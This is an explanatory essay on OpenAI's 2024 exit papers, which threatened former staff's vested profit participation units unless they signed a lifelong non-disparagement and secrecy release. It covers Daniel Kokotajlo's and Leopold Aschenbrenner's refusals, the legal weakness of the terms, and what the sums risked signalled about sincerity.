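# The vested equity OpenAI researchers risked in 2024 by refusing non-disparagement terms, as a costly signal

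## OpenAI equity, exit agreements and the idea of a costly signal

In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had joined OpenAI two years earlier, resigned because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. OpenAI asked him, like everyone who left, to sign exit papers that included a lifelong promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused because he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI later, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He estimated that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth in a comment on the forum LessWrong, where a user called simeon_c had suggested that donors repay some of it.

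The terms became public the next month, when Kelsey Piper described them in Vox (*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, 2024). OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, and within a week it said it was dropping the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers. Kokotajlo therefore risked this money but did not lose it. Kevin Roose's June 2024 report in the New York Times, which the NZ Herald also ran, described him as "prepared to forfeit all of it".

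Many people took the size of that sum as a reason to listen to him. Whether it is a good reason depends partly on what kind of property the equity was and what signing would have stopped him from saying.

### How OpenAI paid its staff

Start-ups usually promise a new employee a block of equity, a stake in the company, which the employee earns in instalments. An instalment "vests" once the employee has worked long enough to keep it. Unvested equity normally goes back to the company when someone leaves, and nobody in this dispute objected to that. Piper wrote in a second article for Vox that tech workers tend to think of vested equity as theirs, something the company can no more take back than salary it has already paid. When Kokotajlo first mentioned giving up equity, one commenter on LessWrong assumed he meant the unvested part, since that is what people ordinarily lose by quitting.

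OpenAI's equity grants vested by a quarter each year for four years, according to the pay-tracking site Levels.fyi, which Raines cites in *OpenAI isn't selling equity*. On that schedule, someone who joined in 2022 and left in April 2024, as Kokotajlo did, would have vested between a quarter and a little over half of a first grant. He would have lost the unvested part whether or not he signed the exit agreement.

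OpenAI gave its staff profit participation units, or PPUs, which entitle the holder to a share of the company's future profits, if there are any, rather than ownership of part of the company, as ordinary shares would. The arrangement dates from March 2019, when OpenAI, until then a nonprofit research lab, set up a commercial arm under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) presented this as a compromise. The company could raise capital and recruit people with "startup-like equity", but investors and employees could earn only up to a fixed cap, and everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times their money. Everyone who took a stake also signed a statement that the company's mission came first, even at the expense of some or all of that stake.

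The difference from shares matters most when a company is losing money. Shareholders in a loss-making firm can still do well if it lists on a stock exchange, as Uber did without ever having made a profit. A PPU in a company that never turns a profit pays nothing, unless the holder has sold it to someone more hopeful. And OpenAI was a long way from profit: Raines cites an estimate in The Information that it could lose $5 billion in 2024. The dollar value of a PPU was therefore whatever investors had last paid employees for one, and OpenAI used that same price to tell recruits what their offers were worth. (All of this describes 2024. Since OpenAI's restructuring the profit caps have gone and employees hold regular equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.)

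Vested equity in OpenAI was hard to sell. An employee of Google can sell vested stock on the open market, but employees of a private company mostly have to wait for a tender offer, a sale the company organises in which holders may sell to buyers it has approved. Companies used to hold tender offers as one-off events or to prepare for a stock-market listing. Equity is a weak inducement to staff who cannot sell it. Milanesi (2019) explains in *The Rise of the Secondary Trading of Private Company Shares* that firms now stay private for longer, and that many have made regular sales part of how they recruit and keep staff.

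OpenAI had held three tender rounds by June 2024, and told employees it would try to hold about one a year. According to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars*, these sales were the only way to cash out in the near term, because no public listing was expected and the company was too expensive for any likely acquirer. Former employees typically sold months after current ones. In at least two of the rounds, they could sell no more than $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current employees. One former employee, commenting on the LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, said they would have sold sooner if the gaps between sales had been shorter, and that OpenAI had also not allowed them to give units to charity or to a colleague.

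A PPU holder therefore depended on the company for both the units and the chance to sell them. A holder who can never sell their units is not much better off than one whose units the company has cancelled, at least until the profits arrive.

A round that closed in February 2024 set the share price for people who left OpenAI that spring. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, led the round, which valued the company at $86 billion (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024)). By December the valuation had reached $157 billion, and about 400 current and former employees were preparing to sell shares to the Japanese group SoftBank. Only people who had received their stock more than two years earlier could take part, Fortune (2024) reported. In July 2026, a former OpenAI researcher who had just founded a company told Fortune (2026) that he was trying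 not to think about his OpenAI equity, which was vested but still locked up.

OpenAI employees, like those at many start-ups, often received most of their expected pay as equity, Vox reported. Growth increased that share, because a grant is a number of units. If the unit price triples between the job offer and the vesting date, that part of the employee's pay triples too, while the salary stays the same. OpenAI's valuation soared after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and many early employees found themselves with millions of dollars on paper. Stock-based pay has remained high, averaging $1.5 million per employee (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). For many people, a threat to their vested equity was a threat to most of what they had earned at OpenAI.

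### What a signature would have stopped him saying

Journalists and forum users often call all the exit terms an "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement), which conflates promises that do quite different things.

A confidentiality agreement bars an employee from revealing what the company keeps private. It would forbid saying "the new model failed a safety test last month" if the speaker knew that only from work, but it would allow "I think the company is moving too fast", which reveals nothing private. Kokotajlo had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined. Refusing the exit papers spared him new obligations, but the earlier agreement still applied after he left.

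A non-disparagement clause covers criticism, whatever its source, and truth is usually no defence. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes a Georgia case in which former employees who had signed such a clause told others, accurately, that their old employer was under investigation for insurance fraud and other crimes. The state's Court of Appeals upheld the judgment against them. These clauses can also cover opinions. Calling someone a bad manager "in my opinion" is not defamation, which requires a false statement of fact, but a lawyer at the law firm Mintz (2025) recommends wording non-disparagement clauses broadly enough to cover such remarks.

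Kokotajlo explained in an email to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The confidentiality agreement would let him repeat this to a newspaper because it reveals no secret, but on any ordinary reading the non-disparagement clause would forbid it.

In a release of claims, the departing employee gives up the right to sue over things that happened on the job. A release would rule out a lawsuit over being dismissed because of age, for example, but on its own it would not stop the employee from telling the same story to a reporter. Employers normally pay for a release with severance money. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements* states that the payment must be something the employee is not already entitled to, so holiday pay already earned does not count. OpenAI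 called its exit contract a "general release", the usual name for this fairly routine document, but the contract also held the non-disparagement and secrecy clauses, and what the employee got for signing was equity that had already vested.

The refusal gave Kokotajlo less freedom to speak than it might seem. The former employee who complained about the gaps between sales also pointed out that confidentiality already covers any criticism based on what someone saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. On this view, Kokotajlo kept the right to say what he thought, but not to disclose the inside observations behind his opinion.

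People who have signed confidentiality agreements disagree about how restrictive they are. In the thread that simeon_c started, one commenter who had signed about three with OpenAI considered them perfectly reasonable, and thought non-disparagement agreements "way more problematic". Another replied that in practice people are unsure what they may say and end up sharing almost nothing about the organisation. This is probably true of many ex-employees, and it makes the freedom Kokotajlo kept look smaller. Still, someone unsure of the limits of a confidentiality agreement is better placed to speak than someone who has also signed an agreement that forbids criticism outright.

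### Costly signals

An outsider who hears a former employee call OpenAI reckless is in much the same position as someone buying a used car. Only the seller knows whether the engine is sound, and every seller says it is. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to that year's economics prize, describes how sellers of bad cars can then crowd out sellers of good ones, preventing sales that would have suited both sides.

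Now suppose one seller offers to pay for all repairs for a year. If the car is good, the offer will cost the seller very little. If the car is a wreck, the repairs could cost more than the sale brings in, so the owner of a wreck will not make the offer. The buyer can therefore learn something from the offer that the seller's word alone could not show. The offer is a costly signal, an act from which observers can learn about a person's traits because people without those traits would lose too much by doing it. Michael Spence, one of the three economists who shared the 2001 prize, developed the idea for education. Productive workers know more about their own productivity than employers do, and can get a degree to show it (Econlib's *Michael Spence*).

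A signal is useful only if it costs more for the people the buyer wants to screen out. If the repair offer cost the owner of a good car as much as the owner of a wreck, the buyer would learn nothing about the engine from it, however large the bill.

People usually risk little by criticising a former employer, and they may do it because they hold a grudge, enjoy attention or now work for a rival. Giving up most of a family's savings to be free to criticise is a much larger sacrifice. Someone with only a mild grievance would probably sign, keep the equity and say nothing, while someone who believed the danger was grave, and that speaking might help, could well refuse. The refusal might therefore be treated as a signal of that belief, but the inference needs care because people also differ in how rich they are and in what they might gain from a reputation for courage.

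OpenAI's assurance that it never cancelled any vested equity matters less here than it might seem, because what a choice reveals about a person depends on what they expected when they made it. Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong of "the equity I gave up", as if it were already gone.

But even a very good costly signal can show only that the speaker believes the warning, not that the warning is correct. In June 2024 Kokotajlo put the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a program able to do anything a human can) would arrive by 2027 at 50%, and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. In an earlier job he had predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050, and he changed his mind after seeing how quickly the technology was improving. There is no reason to doubt that he meant both AGI forecasts when he made them, but they are more than twenty years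 apart, so they cannot both be close to the truth. The equity he risked is evidence that he meant the 70% estimate, but whether that estimate was sensible depends on facts about AI.

Sincerity still has some indirect bearing on accuracy, because an honest report from someone well placed to know is better evidence than a dishonest one, and forecasting AI progress was part of Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI. How much better depends on what he could see there and what colleagues who saw the same things concluded. Both are hard for outsiders to check because of the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined.

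## How the exit papers tied vested equity to silence

On 22 May 2024, five days after Piper's first article, Vox published OpenAI documents that included the agreement governing staff equity, the letter OpenAI sent to people who resigned, and the general release it wanted them to sign. Employees accepted the equity terms when they took the job, but they normally saw the release only when they left, perhaps years later, when they already thought of the equity as theirs.

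### The 60-day rule

OpenAI's staff held units in Aestas Management Company, LLC, rather than in OpenAI directly. That company was above Aestas, LLC (2023) in the ownership structure, and OpenAI managed both. The operating agreement of Aestas, LLC, dated 10 April 2023, covers what happens when a member leaves, and these rules applied equally to employees who held units through the management company.

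Employees who resigned kept their vested units only if they signed a general release of claims within 60 days. Otherwise their units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero", effective from the day they left, and they would have to return anything the units had paid out since. Under the agreement's wording, cancellation was automatic unless someone stepped in to prevent it.

The release also had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". Anyone who accepted units had therefore agreed to later sign a document that OpenAI had not shown them and could largely write as it liked. A few limits, none of which mentions criticism, prevented OpenAI from using the release to take away a leaver's right to indemnification, payments it had failed to make through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or rights over events after the departure.

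In its exit letter, OpenAI (2024) repeated the rule, telling departing employees that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep any vested units. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019.

This alone might not have alarmed a new hire, who would probably have expected only a routine waiver of the right to sue.

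### What the release contained

In much of the general release, the leaver gave up claims for discrimination, unpaid bonuses, defamation, breaches of whistleblower law and a great deal else, including claims they did not yet know they had. In return, the leaver would "retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date", a line Piper recalled as the first real shock of the reporting. OpenAI offered nothing else, not even severance pay.

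The non-disparagement clause came in the fourteenth of 25 paragraphs. The departing employee promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause covered remarks about OpenAI and its officers, directors, employees, investors and lawyers. It had no exception for true statements and no end date. The wording about reputation probably covered telling a newspaper that the company is reckless, but not complaining to a friend over dinner.

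OpenAI did not promise in return not to disparage the departing employee. The non-disparagement paragraph also barred the employee from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and current or prospective employees. Advising a friend against taking a job there might have broken this term.

The secrecy clause was even stricter. Departing employees had to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever", and could reveal them only to a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, which the release defined as a spouse or partner, parents and children. If any of those people talked, the former employee was liable. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would be a violation. The clause covers the agreement's terms rather than its existence, but the difference is small in practice, because a former employee who told a reporter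 "I can't criticise OpenAI because of something I signed" would be disclosing one of the terms. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee was content or had signed away the right to complain.

Signing did not make the equity safe either. If OpenAI established that someone had broken the agreement, it could recover any payments made under it, and the release counted equity as a payment. It could also seek damages, legal fees and an injunction. A person who signed, kept their units and criticised the company three years later would, on paper, have put the same units at risk again. (The list of breaches also includes non-competition obligations, although no paragraph of the release contains any. Someone may have adapted the text from an older form.)

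The exit papers still let departing employees report OpenAI to a state or federal agency and help with its investigation, though they gave up any money that might come of it. They could also discuss sexual harassment, obey court orders and use any rights to organise with colleagues that the law does not let workers waive. These exceptions help a good deal with a complaint about pay or discrimination, but less with a worry about how OpenAI will behave once its systems approach human-level intelligence, since much of that worry does not obviously involve a broken law.

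### Seven days to sign

By signing, departing employees also confirmed that they were acting voluntarily, "without any duress or undue influence", and that they either had a lawyer or had chosen to do without one. They had little time to find a lawyer, because the release became void if they did not sign it within seven days.

The equity agreement allowed 60 days for the release, but the exit papers allowed only a week. Departing employees could keep their units only with a release that OpenAI accepted, so anyone who missed the one-week deadline would have needed a new release from OpenAI before the 60 days ran out.

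Vox found the seven-day limit in two people's papers. One had asked for another week to review the documents, and a company representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". The other had asked for two more weeks, and a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that "we're just doing things by the book".

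In *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a conversation with someone who drafts such employment agreements for a living. This person got in touch, before reading Vox's documents, to argue that OpenAI's conduct was mostly standard. They thought that anyone who receives equity should expect to sign a non-disparagement clause, and that anyone who signs without consulting a lawyer has only themselves to blame. But they thought it unfair to stretch a "release of claims" into a permanent ban on criticism and forbid the signer to mention the ban. They also called the seven-day limit highly unusual and unacceptable, and said 21 days would be more typical for an expiring offer. This is second-hand testimony from an anonymous source, but it carries some weight because the source had set out to defend the company.

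The deadline may have been flexible. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI always extended it when someone pushed back, though he can only be generalizing from the handful of cases that leaked. If he is right, the seven-day limit was a bluff. An employee could find that out only by pushing back, and according to Vox, most gave in.

### From cancelling units to blocking their sale

One former employee declined to sign the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then sent him different papers, in which it dropped the warning that he could lose his units but said that if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events or other liquidity opportunities" that the company arranged. He would still own the units, but he could not sell them in the only sales likely to take place for years.

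OpenAI had a stronger legal basis for threatening to exclude people from tender offers than for its earlier threat to cancel their units. The earlier threat relied on the claim that a "general release" could include a lifelong ban on criticism. Excluding someone required only the operating agreement of Aestas, LLC, which lets the manager decide which holders may take part in a tender offer, how many units they may sell, at what price and when. Holders could not avoid this by finding their own buyer, because any transfer needed the company's consent.

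CNBC saw the same warning in exit papers, and a condition that anyone taking part in a sale comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". That condition could apply to people who had signed as well as those who had not. Vox pointed out that the company could bar a critic from every sale and still truthfully say it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

When Vox asked whether OpenAI had used this tactic or planned to, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". This did not answer the question, because the warning was about what people had signed, not where they worked. In June the company told CNBC that it had offered all "eligible" current and former employees the chance to sell, wherever they worked and whatever they had signed on leaving. But OpenAI decided who was eligible,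 so this did not rule out excluding people who refused to sign. Still, neither outlet reported that the company had excluded anyone for refusing.

### The power to buy units back

The operating agreement also let the company redeem a former employee's units at any time, "in its sole and absolute discretion", for cash equal to their fair market value. This power worried former employees, and signing the release did not protect them from it.

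Former employees told CNBC that every time they received a grant of units, they had to send the US tax authorities a document stating that its fair market value was $0. CNBC saw a copy. Some holders wondered whether OpenAI could use that valuation to pay nothing for their units in a compulsory sale at a fair price.

OpenAI probably could not have justified buying back vested units at $0. The tax documents concerned a grant's value on the day the employee received it. A PPU pays only out of future profits, so a value of zero on that day is at least arguable. The same figure is much harder to defend years later, after outside investors have paid large sums for the same kind of unit. Mowshowitz, who was scathing about OpenAI throughout the affair, half hoped the company would try it, but granted that this was little comfort to the people holding the units. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never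 required anyone to sell back units at $0.

Even a fair price could leave a holder worse off, because the company would choose when to buy. A former employee the company bought out in the spring of 2024 would have missed the gain when its valuation nearly doubled by December.

The company also had a separate power to cancel vested units. It could use this power on members it removed for cause or because it judged in good faith that keeping them would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and in a few more technical cases. Vox described this as a power over anyone OpenAI dismissed. It is unclear whether the company could have used it against a critic who had already resigned, since under the exit letter that person had already withdrawn as a member. The former employees Piper spoke to worried less about any one clause than about how many there were, because OpenAI could promise not to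 use one and still have the others.

### Whose names were on the papers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the operating agreement of Aestas, LLC for both sides. He signed once for the OpenAI company that managed Aestas and twice for the members, because the same company held their power of attorney. Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel, and Kwon, as general counsel, signed the exit letter, which plainly stated the 60-day rule. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the general release.

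OpenAI was still using these terms shortly before they became public. Mowshowitz notes that some of the papers Vox obtained were dated 29 April 2024, less than three weeks before Piper's first article, and again had Lightcap's signature. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman had known about the threat to equity, which he denied.

### How credible the threat was

Sources close to OpenAI told Piper that they understood the company's assurance about never cancelling vested equity to be a change of policy. When Piper asked a spokesperson about this, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

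Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI could have cancelled no one's units while telling each person who resigned that theirs were at risk. The company later said it had not taken equity away "even when people didn't sign the departure documents", which implies that some people had left without signing and kept their units. In those cases OpenAI must not have applied its own 60-day rule, which is fair evidence that the threat to cancel was partly a bluff.

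It is weaker evidence about what OpenAI would have done to someone who refused to sign and attacked the company in public. A company rarely has to decide whether to carry out a threat if nearly everyone gives in to it. Someone who left without signing and said nothing gave OpenAI little reason to cancel their units, and cancelling them would have risked a lawsuit that exposed the arrangement.

A lawyer who posts as Vilfredo's Ghost also gave reasons to doubt that a court would have backed the company, in *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees* on the Effective Altruism Forum. A contract needs a "meeting of the minds", meaning that both sides understand what they are agreeing to. People who agree to sign a general release expect to give up the right to sue, not the right to criticise. New terms also need something new in exchange. An employer can usually impose them on current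 staff by offering continued employment, but people who are leaving already have a right to their vested units, so letting them keep those units gives them nothing new.

The lawyer had not seen the contracts and was not licensed in California or Delaware, the states whose law was most likely to apply. According to the post, the argument could also fail if the original contract defined "general release" unusually, or if OpenAI had added an incentive, such as a promise not to disparage the employee.

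The documents Vox published a few days later bear on both points. Under the general release, the leaver gets nothing beyond the vested units. On the definition, OpenAI could point to its right to a release acceptable to it in "form and substance". But the same passage describes a release of claims about matters "up to and including" the time of the departure, and a promise never to criticise the company is not a claim and concerns the future. If "acceptable" let OpenAI add any terms it wanted, it could have demanded almost anything in exchange for the units, and a court might well be reluctant to read the contract that way.

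OpenAI could have replied that the employee never owned the units unconditionally, because the duty to sign a release came with them from the start, and so keeping them was a real benefit. That seems too simple, because the employee could not see the release's terms in advance, but the argument is not frivolous, and a departing employee would have had to pay a lawyer to answer it.

Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, was speaking about OpenAI's control over resales when he told CNBC that the company seemed to be "playing hardball" but was far from the only one to do so. He said private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over how they repurchase their equity. Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps tech workers sell shares in private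 companies, agreed that these companies have wide latitude over tender offers as long as the contract provides for it, though he thought that treating former staff as opponents was bad for morale.

The threat to leave someone off the list for the next sale sounded milder than the threat to cancel their units, but it was probably more credible. The company could have done it easily, it would have been hard to contest, and few outsiders would have noticed. Cancelling units would have been unusual and open to challenge in court, and it would have looked terrible.

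Even a doubtful threat can be expensive to ignore. Suppose someone had $2 million in vested units and saw a one in ten chance of losing them by refusing to sign. Refusing would cost that person $200,000 on average, before legal fees, while signing would cost no money. Most people leaving a job would not give up that much to stay free to criticise their old employer.

Departing employees also had little evidence for judging how likely OpenAI was to take back their vested equity. The best evidence that it might not was that it had never done so, but the company does not seem to have told this to the people it was pressing to sign. Former colleagues who had been through the same process could have described how OpenAI responded when someone pushed back, but those who had signed were not allowed to discuss the terms.

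## Who refused to sign and how much they stood to lose

Kokotajlo had as little information as anyone else when he decided how seriously to take the threat. He has described the decision in comments on LessWrong, a public statement of 4 June 2024 and a long interview in April 2025, and these accounts fit together well.

### Kokotajlo's decision

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo as a governance researcher and asked him to forecast AI progress. In his June statement, which Mowshowitz reprinted in his thezvi blog post *OpenAI #8*, he wrote that he had joined hoping the company would put much more into safety research as its systems improved, but that it never did. In 2023 he told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo said in a New York Times report, which the NZ Herald also ran, that Altman claimed to agree but not much changed.

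Kokotajlo also complained that the joint OpenAI and Microsoft board, which was supposed to review new models before release, rarely slowed anything down. He said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained an unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft disputed this and said the tests had not used any OpenAI model. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, writing to his team that "the world isn't ready, and we aren't ready."

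Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the loss of equity appeared near the top of OpenAI's exit papers, while the promise not to criticise the company appeared only a couple of pages later. He knew that several friends had signed on their last day without reading the whole thing, and he thought some of them never noticed what they had agreed to.

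Kokotajlo did notice the clause. He and his wife talked about it for a while, asked friends and got some legal advice. He did not know whether it was standard practice. He has since heard that non-disparagement agreements are fairly common in tech, but that companies more often offer a bonus for signing than threaten equity people already have.

Kokotajlo's refusal was not inevitable. He said there was a very strong argument for signing and then criticising OpenAI anyway, which was that the company would never dare to sue him or touch his equity. He imagines that many of the people who had read the papers accepted this. But the argument works better for someone who is relaxed about breaking contracts, and Kokotajlo told Patel that he had been frightened throughout, more than he needed to be, and above all of accidentally breaking the law and being sued. Signing and then criticising OpenAI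 would also still have put his equity at risk, because the general release let the company go after the equity of anyone who signed and then broke the agreement.

The money mattered less to him than its size suggests. His family was not poor after two years on an OpenAI salary, and he said the equity made basically no difference to how well they lived. He also thought superintelligent AI would probably transform the world by the end of the decade, and he asked himself what he would rather have afterward.

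In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one reader argued that money will be useless once AI transforms the world, since everyone will then be either dead or living in a utopia. Others replied that you might want the money before then, for instance to pay for AI safety work. In simeon_c's thread, another reader asked whether Kokotajlo's freedom to speak was worth more than the good the extra money could have done, supposing he would have spent it altruistically. Kokotajlo wrote in the same thread that he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

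One commenter thought refusing was clearly worth it for Kokotajlo, who had a decent chance of getting a leadership or policy job in AI safety. The commenter thought that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a leading AI company should probably be ruled out of such jobs. If enough people in the field agreed, signing would have hurt his job prospects, a loss nobody could measure in dollars.

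Kokotajlo told OpenAI that he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical. According to his June statement, the company accepted this and they parted ways. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

He told Patel that he had imagined only a little news story and some AI safety people congratulating him on standing up to the company. He had not expected journalists to take his side, or OpenAI's own employees to press for a change of policy.

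The equity first came up in public almost by accident. simeon_c said the post proposing a reward for Kokotajlo took ten minutes to write on a Friday morning. Another user, habryka, was considering raising money to repay part of the loss and asked Kokotajlo how much he had given up. Kokotajlo replied with the estimate of 85%. Piper's first article, published on Friday 17 May 2024, already mentions that he had publicly confirmed giving up what was probably a huge sum, so the exchange most likely began on Friday 10 May or one of the few Fridays before it.

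### What 85% and $1.7 million imply

The equity made up 85% of the family's net worth, counting the equity itself. Another commenter asked Kokotajlo whether, for every $85 he gave up, he had $100 left or $15 left, and he said $15. If he had $100 left, the equity would have been $85 out of $185, or about 46%.

The next month, he told the New York Times that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million. If that was 85% of his family's wealth, the family had about $2.0 million in total ($1.7 million divided by 0.85), including about $0.3 million apart from the equity.

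This calculation joins two statements made weeks apart, and Kokotajlo did not present either number as exact. In the LessWrong comment he said it was unclear how to value the equity, and that it was probably about 85% "at least". If the true share was 90%, the total would change little, but the family would have had a little under $0.2 million left. TIME later put the equity at approximately $2 million, which at 85% would leave about $0.35 million. The $1.7 million figure is better because the New York Times attributed it to Kokotajlo himself.

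The $1.7 million was a pre-tax value on paper, and he could turn it into cash only if OpenAI let him take part in a tender offer. In at least two earlier tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million each, so he might have been able to sell his whole stake in one sale.

By resigning, Kokotajlo was certain to lose his unvested equity, whether or not he signed the exit papers. OpenAI's grants vested over four years and he stayed for about two, so if he had only one grant, roughly half of it was still unvested when he left. At the same price, that half was also worth about $1.7 million, though he would have had to work two more years to earn it.

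### What became of the units

Kokotajlo kept his vested equity. He confirmed this in May 2024, the same month OpenAI promised never to take away anyone's. The dates suggest that the company never had to decide whether to carry out its threat to take his equity. He resigned in April and had 60 days to sign the exit papers, so his deadline was 31 May at the earliest, and OpenAI had dropped the policy by 22 May.

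simeon_c later wrote that Piper's reporting had pushed OpenAI to "give back" the units. That is a natural way to put it, since Kokotajlo had written them off, but on this timeline OpenAI had nothing to give back. The reporting removed the threat before it fell due. Kokotajlo told Patel that he had taken a leap and that it had worked out better than he expected.

If he has kept the units, they are probably worth much more now. If the $1.7 million was based on OpenAI's February 2024 valuation of $86 billion, and his units have tracked its share price since, his stake gains about $2 million for every $100 billion added to the valuation, ignoring dilution from new shares.

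However, a valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, so it also rises when the company issues more shares. If investors put $10 billion into a company worth $90 billion, its valuation becomes $100 billion, but the existing shares are worth no more than before. The earlier holders now own 90% of the company, a dilution of 10%. OpenAI has raised a great deal of money since 2024 and pays its staff heavily in stock, so the dilution has probably been substantial. The table shows what the stake would be worth if shares issued since February 2024 made up none, 20% or 40% of the company.

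| OpenAI's valuation | No dilution | 20% dilution | 40% dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $157 billion (late 2024) | $3.1 million | $2.5 million | $1.9 million |
| $500 billion (employee share sale, October 2025) | $9.9 million | $7.9 million | $5.9 million |
| $1 trillion (for comparison) | $19.8 million | $15.8 million | $11.9 million |

At the October 2025 price, the stake was worth roughly $6 million to $10 million, about four to six times its value when he refused to sign. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI's restructuring converted his profit participation units into ordinary equity on terms that preserved their value. If the terms were worse, the stake was worth less.

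Any of these sums may still be hard to access. The former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Fortune in July 2026 said that his locked-up equity was a huge proportion of his net worth and that he was stressed about what would happen to it.

Kokotajlo could not have known in April 2024 how far the price would rise. But he thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2027, which gave him more reason than most to expect a leading AI company to become very valuable. Given his beliefs, he was probably risking more than $1.7 million, though he also expected money to matter less in that future.

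### Leopold Aschenbrenner's refusal

Leopold Aschenbrenner also turned down OpenAI's terms that spring. He worked on the company's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI fired him shortly before Kokotajlo left. He said on Patel's podcast, in an interview Mowshowitz summarised, that he had written a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to keep out spies, and had shared it with the board after a serious security incident. OpenAI's main official reason for firing him was that he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner said the document in question contained nothing confidential, and that he was told that without the memo he would only have received a warning.

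OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner just before his "cliff", when a new employee's first equity vests. According to him, the equity was worth close to $1 million, and OpenAI offered to let him have it if he signed the exit documents, which he refused to do.

Aschenbrenner declined an offer, whereas Kokotajlo risked equity he had already earned. Without any exit papers, Aschenbrenner would have left with no equity and Kokotajlo with $1.7 million worth. OpenAI was offering to pay Aschenbrenner for his signature, much as other employers do with severance money, but it was asking Kokotajlo to sign to keep his own pay. The argument that the exit contract was invalid because the employee got nothing new in return would therefore have been little use to Aschenbrenner. Kokotajlo made much the same point to Patel, and assumed this was why OpenAI had felt no need to back down in Aschenbrenner's case.

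The choice may have felt similar to both men, since each could have a large sum and a duty to keep quiet, or neither. Aschenbrenner may have lost more, because Kokotajlo kept his equity and, as far as Kokotajlo knew, Aschenbrenner never received any, though Patel wasn't sure. It is harder to compare what the money meant to them, because Aschenbrenner's account does not give the sum as a share of his wealth.

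Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI had timed the firing to use the equity as leverage. It might have, but Aschenbrenner himself attributed the firing to the memo, and the date alone is weak evidence of a second motive. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Jacob Coxon also gave up equity by leaving Anthropic two months before it would have vested.

### How many others refused

Patel told Kokotajlo that "nobody had done this before" and asked why he had been the first to call OpenAI's bluff. Patel inferred this from an exchange Piper had published between Kokotajlo and an OpenAI representative, in which the company seemed unprepared for a refusal, and not from a count of who signed. A few minutes later, Patel said that at least one other person had made the same choice, meaning Aschenbrenner, who had refused before Kokotajlo.

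Piper's second article is better evidence that somebody else held out. It describes an unnamed former employee who declined the first agreement and was then threatened with exclusion from tender offers. He was probably not Kokotajlo, whom Piper had named in her first article and had little reason to hide in her second. In his June statement, Kokotajlo recalled that OpenAI threatened to take his equity after 60 days and that it accepted his decision, but he did not mention tender offers. He could still be the man, since he also took legal advice and said that some of his documents and emails were visible in the Vox story. The unnamed employee may have signed in the end, because the story stops at the second set of papers.

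OpenAI's own remark about people who had not signed also suggests this, but we can't tell from it how many there were, or whether they had refused on principle or just never returned the form.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* is the most thorough attempt at a count. It gives an incomplete list of former staff and concludes that over 500 people may have signed. It also asked anyone not bound by the terms to say so, and seven people had done so by the time its footnotes were written. Kokotajlo is the only one listed as having been offered the agreement and turned it down. Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger were not bound, either because they did not sign or because OpenAI never asked them to. Chris Painter, Geoffrey Irving and Remco Zwetsloot, who reported not signing, seem to be the other three.

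Not signing does not show that someone risked a lot of money, because some people who didn't sign had no equity for OpenAI to threaten. One commenter left before reaching the vesting cliff and never had any vested equity, and another never owned any equity in the company.

The figure of 500 needs the same caution, because it comes from a list of former OpenAI employees, not from signed contracts, and some of them left before the company began granting equity in 2019. One commenter who worked there in 2017 signed a non-disparagement agreement but had no equity to lose. Others had equity but did not see the danger. One former employee who signed and later sold everything was pretty sure it had never occurred to them that OpenAI could take the equity back, and had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable or factual criticism. The number of people who understood the terms, had a lot to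 lose and signed anyway must be well below 500.

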